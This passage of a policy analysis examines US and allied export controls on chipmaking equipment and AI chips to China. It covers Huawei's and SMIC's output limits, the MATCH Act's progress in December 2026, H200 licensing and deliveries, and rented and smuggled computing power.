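Epoch AI expects the gap in HBM to shrink as CXMT and the smaller maker XMC start many more wafers and improve their yields. Huawei could then build more chips, but each would still be much weaker than Nvidia's. To get more computing power from the same memory, a designer has to put more logic beside each gigabyte. TSMC can do this partly by making transistors smaller. SMIC's transistors are about half as densely packed, so Huawei needs roughly twice the silicon area for the same number of them, from wafers that yield few good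 dies. The number of good dies then limits Huawei's output more than memory does, and that number is low in large part because SMIC has to work without EUV.

Lithography explains only part of the ninefold advantage, though. Twice the density accounts for a factor of two, and most of the remaining factor of 4.5 must come from larger packages, chip design and Nvidia's choice of how much memory to include.

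That last choice has a large effect. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will perform 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and carry 256 GB of memory, or 148 trillion operations per second for each gigabyte. Huawei's 960DT will have about 14 trillion per gigabyte, so Nvidia's chip would lead by nearly 11 times. (Epoch AI's figure of 9 is for all the chips Nvidia will sell that year.) Early reports put the Rubin Ultra's memory at about 1,000 GB. With that much memory and the same speed, its lead per gigabyte would be 2.7 times, no larger than Nvidia's lead in 2026. Much of the predicted shift therefore comes from Nvidia using scarce memory more sparingly, and Huawei could try to do the same if SMIC supplied enough dies.

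The shift is also smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as generating text. Nvidia has no advantage in bandwidth per gigabyte in 2026 but a 2.9-fold advantage in 2028. Its lead in total bandwidth falls from 71-fold to 32-fold over the same period, and still comes more from memory supply than from bandwidth per gigabyte.

All this depends on CXMT expanding as planned. In October 2026, only 20–30% of its newest HBM met specifications, so the export controls on memory could stay effective longer than Epoch AI's median forecast implies.

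### Whether the controls sped up China's own industry

ASML has repeatedly criticised the bill to restrict its DUV sales. It argues that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmakers and so defeat its purpose, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which relays a DIGITIMES report. ASML has an interest in saying so, but there is some evidence for the claim.

The best evidence is the change in how customers treat Chinese toolmakers. SMEE has made lithography machines since 2002, but Chinese foundries had little reason to accept anything worse than ASML's machines while they could buy them. Now SMIC and CXMT keep testing Chinese tools even when this lowers their yields. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei as a central organiser that backs lithography suppliers and connects them with chipmakers, including SMIC.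 Huawei buys few lithography machines directly for its phone or network businesses, and it would hardly have taken on this role if TSMC could still make its chips.

Money and people have since moved into Chinese lithography. Aishengna, the company behind China's new immersion machines, was founded in August 2023, a month before the first Dutch licensing rules for DUV took effect. The state funds it through shareholders that The Straits Times names as Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. The EUV project in Shenzhen used large bonuses to recruit former ASML engineers.

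Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014 and in 2015 published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that included semiconductors. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC both date from 2016, two years before Washington began pressing the Dutch over EUV and eight years before it restricted HBM. China would have spent heavily on chips without the controls, so they don't account for all the progress since.

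The controls probably sped up Chinese lithography, mainly by giving toolmakers customers who had no better choice. The plans from before 2018 provided money, but they couldn't make foundries use poor machines when good ones were for sale. How many years this has saved is unknown.

Even if the controls greatly sped up domestic toolmaking, that wouldn't show they had backfired. Suppose a country imports 100 machines a year until a ban cuts that to 20. The ban also spurs domestic makers, who can supply 100 a year by year 10 instead of year 15. The country loses 80 machines a year for ten years, or 800 in total. It gains none back in the next five years, because without the ban it could have kept importing 100 a year.

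The ban on EUV sales to China could both speed up substitution and lower chip output. ASML's customers have sold chips made with EUV since 2019. If a Chinese machine reaches volume production in 2035, SMIC will have gone without EUV for 16 years, even if the ban brought that date forward by ten years.

The ban would do the United States more harm than good only if faster substitution had further effects. China's industry might grow larger than it would have with imports and start to compete abroad. The United States would also lose the ability to cut off supplies in a later crisis, because China would depend less on imported machines. These long-term harms are serious, but they have to be weighed against many years of lower Chinese output. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development matter most will give the long-term harms less weight.

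There is little sign so far that Chinese machines are replacing imports. Aishengna planned to make only about five machines in 2026, while China was importing dozens each year. China's share of ASML's revenue did fall, from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and about 16% in the first half of 2026, but a fall was to be expected after Chinese companies had bought heavily while they could.

### Closing the gaps with the MATCH Act

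BIS concentrated on foundries in 2025 and 2026, and its one large attempt to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries is suspended until January 2027. Congress has gone further on tools with the MATCH Act, which addresses four gaps: DUV machines that China can still buy, servicing of machines it already has, components, and differences between American and allied rules.

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a draft from March, would have American officials press allies to adopt controls on key equipment for China as a whole. They would also press allies to require licences for anything sent to certain Chinese factories and for servicing equipment there, with a policy of refusing the licences. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography systems to the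 whole country and named five Chinese chip companies. If allies didn't adopt matching rules within 150 days, the US would extend its own foreign direct product rules.

Countrywide controls matter because without them an unlisted foundry can buy machines and use SMIC's process, as Hua Hong is reportedly doing. Manufacturing Dive reports that the MATCH Act targets front companies and subsidiaries, and covers plants run by Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists covered tools ranging from lithography to etching, deposition and measurement, but doesn't mention the bonding machines that Huawei needs for stacked logic.

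China already has hundreds of ASML machines, so the limits on servicing would affect output sooner than the limits on sales. Washington has some leverage here because the lasers in ASML's DUV machines come from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought.

The limits on components would hurt Chinese toolmakers that still import new foreign parts, but not the second-hand trade inside China. That trade may have supplied the Zeiss lenses that Stanciuc describes in the flagship Chinese DUV machine.

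For AI chips, the bill's effect on CXMT could matter more than its effect on SMIC. If the bill kept CXMT at the 30,000 HBM wafers a month forecast for the end of 2026, instead of letting it reach 100,000 by the end of 2028, about 360,000 wafers would supply the chips finished in 2028, rather than 725,000. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would be roughly 22 times instead of 11, and its total lead would stay close to 200 times. In practice, CXMT could still expand somewhat by using Chinese tools and equipment it has already bought.

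A waiting period would give Chinese companies another chance to stockpile. They would struggle to stockpile lithography machines as they did memory, because ASML can't build dozens of extra machines in a few months. They could more easily stockpile spare parts.

### The bill's status on 9 December 2026

The bill has support from both parties. The sponsors of the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) include the Republican James Risch and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. In the House, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, offered a revised text in April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the same day. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) justifies the controls on the grounds that advanced computing is "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". The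 committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that without the restricted tools China "likely won't be able to" make its own chips for years, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Mast's argument is compatible with ASML's, because a ban can both hold China back for years and make its toolmakers work faster.

Supporters then attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text includes the Act and that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told them that the negotiators had softened the Act. It would still require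 a ban on using American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. The Act's effect will depend on which tools those are and how much of the servicing ban survived.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes the package and two bills about finished chips as on track to pass. Lawmakers of both parties became keener on controls after questioning Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling. But Congress dropped a different export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text, and the president would still have to sign it.

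Just before the text appeared, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the MATCH Act too broad and suggested that it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The act's inclusion in the text makes a delay less likely, though it may have been included only because it was softened.

### Objections from allies and toolmakers

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may sell. Members of the Dutch parliament support the government's position, and some want European protection for such companies. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, also says allies should agree on export restrictions together rather than have one ally impose them. A government could object to Washington setting the rules even if it thought the controls worked and accepted every limit in the bill.

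Prime Minister Jetten's claim that the bill is "unnecessary, given the existing rules" is harder to defend, because Chinese companies bought the DUV machines that SMIC uses to make its 7 nm chips under those rules. The existing rules are enough to keep China from getting EUV, but not to limit how many AI chips it can make without it.

Like ASML, some Japanese toolmakers could lose sales under the bill. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as companies it could affect. American companies already face restrictions that some foreign competitors don't, so Lam Research, for example, has good reason to want Tokyo Electron under the same rules. Matching controls would close a gap, but they would also remove a competitive disadvantage for some American firms, which makes it easier for allies to suspect a commercial motive.

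China objects to the whole package and protested in July, when US lawmakers moved to add the three bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Allied cooperation matters more to the outcome than Beijing's protests, because the Netherlands and Japan license most of the foreign machines that China still wants. Washington can claim authority over machines that contain American parts, but it would need help from Dutch and Japanese officials to find out who is servicing them.

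## Whether Huawei's output is a reason to sell Nvidia chips to China

The US also limits how many American AI chips China may buy. Huawei's output in 2026 was too small to be a good reason to allow more sales. Supporters of sales argue that a ban only loses Nvidia customers, because Huawei can supply China anyway. But demand for Ascends exceeded supply that year, so an imported Nvidia chip would mostly have added to China's computing power rather than replaced a Chinese chip.

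### How the rules on finished chips changed

The October 2022 rules barred China from buying AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, according to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations paper, *China's AI Chip Deficit*. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100's TPP is about 15,800. The October 2023 rules changed the thresholds but kept the licence requirement for all of China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

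Nvidia then sold China the H20, a version of its H200 with less than a sixth of the processing power. Gulf News gives an estimate of one million H20s sold in 2024. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales, but in July the government agreed to grant licences. The Republic reports that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD made a revenue-sharing deal with the government in August. But by then Beijing was blocking or discouraging the use of Nvidia chips, citing security. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* reports that China barred its major technology companies from buying them.

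In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the full H200 to "approved customers" in China and collect a 25% fee, according to Adom Online's *US approves sale of Nvidia’s advanced AI chips to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now judges each application on its merits if the exporter meets several conditions:

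- The chip's TPP is below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100s, and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips don't.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau don't exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The exports don't delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.
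- The buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter lists remote users from China and several other countries.

The January rule didn't help Chinese companies buy chips for their data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required licences for those sales since November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Some exporters apparently thought the requirement had lapsed in May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS said the older requirement still applied (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nobody knows how many chips exporters had shipped in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

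In December 2026, BIS still reviewed export licence applications for H200-class chips case by case, with a presumption of denial for anything faster. Since 19 November, another rule has restricted renting American chips to Chinese companies.

### Many approvals and few deliveries

BIS approved far more chips than China received. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it cleared 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

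Beijing held up the deliveries. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reported that none of the approved chips had shipped. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its own chip industry. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

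ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

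Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped selling them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt in November, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China.

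At the $20,000 per chip assumed earlier, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 H200s. The previous quarter's sales add fewer than 45,000, for a total of fewer than 165,000, which is less than a fifth of the number BIS approved. A higher price would make the total smaller.

### The case for selling

The Bureau of Industry and Security barely mentions Huawei in its documents. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents H200 sales as a way to strengthen national security, and the January rule refers to preserving American leadership in AI. McGuire says worry about Huawei as a competitor was part of the reason for the decision.

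Nvidia has more openly made the competitive argument that Huawei will take whatever business Nvidia leaves behind. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

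Supporters also want Chinese developers to keep using CUDA, Nvidia's software, because developers who have written and tuned programs for it have a good reason to buy Nvidia's next chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Leading Chinese developers still trained largely on Nvidia chips in September 2026, even though Nvidia had sold China very few licensed ones over the previous year. Their use of CUDA therefore doesn't depend on H200 sales in the short run, but it could decline over several years, since DeepSeek has already optimised a model for Ascends.

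The last argument is that revenue Nvidia loses may go to Huawei, which can spend it on better chips. The loss hardly affects Nvidia, since its $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China were 2% of its reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Kress said that orders for newer chips would make up for lost business. If Nvidia can sell all its chips elsewhere, a ban on sales to China affects who gets them more than how much Nvidia earns.

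Huawei gains from the shortage because it can charge more. By September 2026, the price of a 950DT card had risen by roughly $6,000–12,000 in two months. That increase would be worth $2–4 billion across the 320,000 cards that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make that year, though part of it only covers higher memory prices. The best argument that Nvidia sales would cut Huawei's revenue is that they could reduce this windfall even if they didn't reduce the number of Ascends sold.

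### McGuire's case against

In December 2025, just after Trump's announcement, McGuire argued that Huawei's weakness showed the controls were working. In his median case, Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and one million in 2026. His aggressive case doubled both figures. Even then, Huawei's output would have only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved.

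His production figures for 2025 were too low. He described 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had already forecast about that many Ascends, and IDC later counted about the same number. His conclusion is still valid because it also holds in the aggressive case. For 2026, his two cases convert to about 650,000 and 1.3 million H100e, and Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 falls between them.

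McGuire's main warning was about the three million H200s he assumed Nvidia might export to China in 2026. The chips would have given China more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make until at least 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split them, each could have built a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

The rule BIS published a month later made that number almost impossible to reach. It limits shipments to China to half of American shipments, so Nvidia would have to deliver six million H200s in the United States before it could send three million to China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make only 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026.

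McGuire also thought Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic, to get permission to buy something better. That explanation looks weaker now, because Washington offered the H200, which is more than six times as powerful, and Beijing still kept most of them out of the mainland. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* instead took the refusal as a sign of confidence in Chinese chips. That is hard to accept as a description of supply in 2026, because Huawei admits it can't meet demand. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, has a better explanation, which holds even while Chinese chips are scarce. According to Technopolis News, he thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia.

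Some objections to H200 sales have little to do with Huawei. A group of Democratic senators said the chips could aid China's military and its cyberattacks on the United States, according to NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Someone who accepts this would oppose the sales even if every H200 replaced an Ascend, because the H200 is the better chip.

### Testing whether imports replace Ascends

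The effect of imports on China's total depends on how many Ascends they displace:

added computing power = imports − Ascend output lost because of the imports

An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so each one counts as 1 H100e. If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s and had reached China, they would have nearly matched the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's whole output in 2026. China's combined supply from Huawei and Nvidia would have doubled, provided that Huawei still sold all its Ascends. By memory bandwidth, the H200s would have been worth 1.26 million H100s, slightly more than all of Huawei's chips.

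The table gives the increase over Huawei's output alone if imports displace no Ascends, for three levels of output and three numbers of H200s.

| Huawei's output in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's output | 165,000 H200s (most that Nvidia is likely to have sold) | 879,000 H200s (number approved) | 3 million H200s (McGuire's case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate: 440,000 H100e | 1.9% | +38% | +200% | +680% |
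| The estimate: 880,000 H100e | 3.8% | +19% | +100% | +340% |
| Twice the estimate: 1.76 million H100e | 7.7% | +9% | +50% | +170% |

If Huawei makes half as much as Epoch AI estimates, the approved Nvidia chips would triple China's supply, and the claim that Huawei can fill the market would be very hard to defend. Even if Huawei makes twice the estimate, the approved chips would increase supply by 50%. Epoch AI considers output that high very unlikely, since its confidence intervals put Huawei's output at no more than 6% of Nvidia's.

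Whether imports would displace Ascends depends on how much computing power China would buy, as well as on Huawei's output. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100e. If Chinese demand is close to that, Huawei would have to make about five times its estimated output to meet it, and doubling production would still leave most of that demand for imports.

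The case for selling is stronger if demand is much lower. If Chinese customers wanted only 2 million H100e in 2026, and Huawei produced as much as Epoch AI estimates, the remaining demand would still cover all 879,000 H200s. If Huawei made twice as much, the remaining demand would cover only 240,000, and nearly three-quarters of the imports would compete with Ascends and take business from Huawei. Rising prices and Huawei's unfilled orders suggest that China wasn't close to that point in 2026.

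When Huawei's output is low, Nvidia imports are more valuable to China and less harmful to Huawei, which should make Beijing more willing to allow them than when output is high. Since Beijing licenses each import, it can let in chips when Ascends are scarce and refuse them when they would take Huawei's customers. American sellers can offer more H200s, but they can't make Beijing accept the ones that would hurt Huawei most.

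Importing Nvidia chips could even help Huawei sell abroad. McGuire points out that with enough Nvidia chips at home, China could export its own. H200s could free up some of the Ascends that Huawei now keeps for Chinese customers.

Counting in H100-equivalents probably understates what the H200s would add. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, below the 79% that Epoch AI's conversion implies. In Huawei's own tests, the 910C reached about 90% of the H100's performance on one carefully tuned model. H200s also come with mature software, and developers can use them for training straight away.

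### Rented and smuggled computing power

Chinese developers can also use chips outside China. Until November 2026, American rules allowed them to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres even when they couldn't buy the same chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from renting chips this way to get round the controls, but gives no figure for how much they rent.

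The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many H100s would take just over a year to complete the main training run of Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading customers over several sites. Operators of data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to keep serving those customers and avoid future export restrictions. The rule also generally requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

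The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. At about $40,000 each, that would buy 1.1–1.6 million B300s, equal to 2.8–3.9 million H100e. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what Chinese companies rent, because data-centre revenue includes networking equipment and the rule also affects buyers in the five countries who have no Chinese customers. Technopolis News mentions critics who trace up to 20% of Nvidia's revenue to Chinese demand of all kinds, but it doesn't name them or explain their method.

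| Source of computing power | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends made in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Licensed H200s sold by October 2026 | Up to 165,000 | Nvidia's revenue, at $20,000 per chip |
| New chips in foreign data centres for Chinese customers, per year | Up to 2.8–3.9 million | Jefferies' forecast, converted at the B300's price |
| Smuggled chips | Unknown | – |

Even if Chinese renters accounted for only a third of the revenue at risk, the new chips they used each year would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's whole output. The November rule could therefore take away far more computing power than the H200 licences supplied. A foreign operator can also cut off access to a rented chip, which it can't do with an H200 in a Chinese data centre.

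A company that loses access to rented chips may want Ascends instead, and supporters of sales could take that as proof that the rule helps Huawei. But until Huawei can make more chips, the extra demand will mainly raise prices and lengthen waiting times. It could also give Chinese developers more reason to improve CANN, and that effect would outlast the shortage.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Few of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026 can have been licensed H200s. If one in five was a smuggled chip as fast as the B300, the smuggled chips would have provided about 340,000 H100e in six months, twice as much as all the licensed H200s. The one-in-five share is an assumption. Technopolis News says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, though it quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened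 in data centres outside China.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that for the controls to succeed, they must prevent large-scale chip smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. Huawei's low output in 2026 is relevant only to the second condition. China's developers could still gain a great deal of computing power from smuggled chips in a year when Huawei fell far short of its plans.
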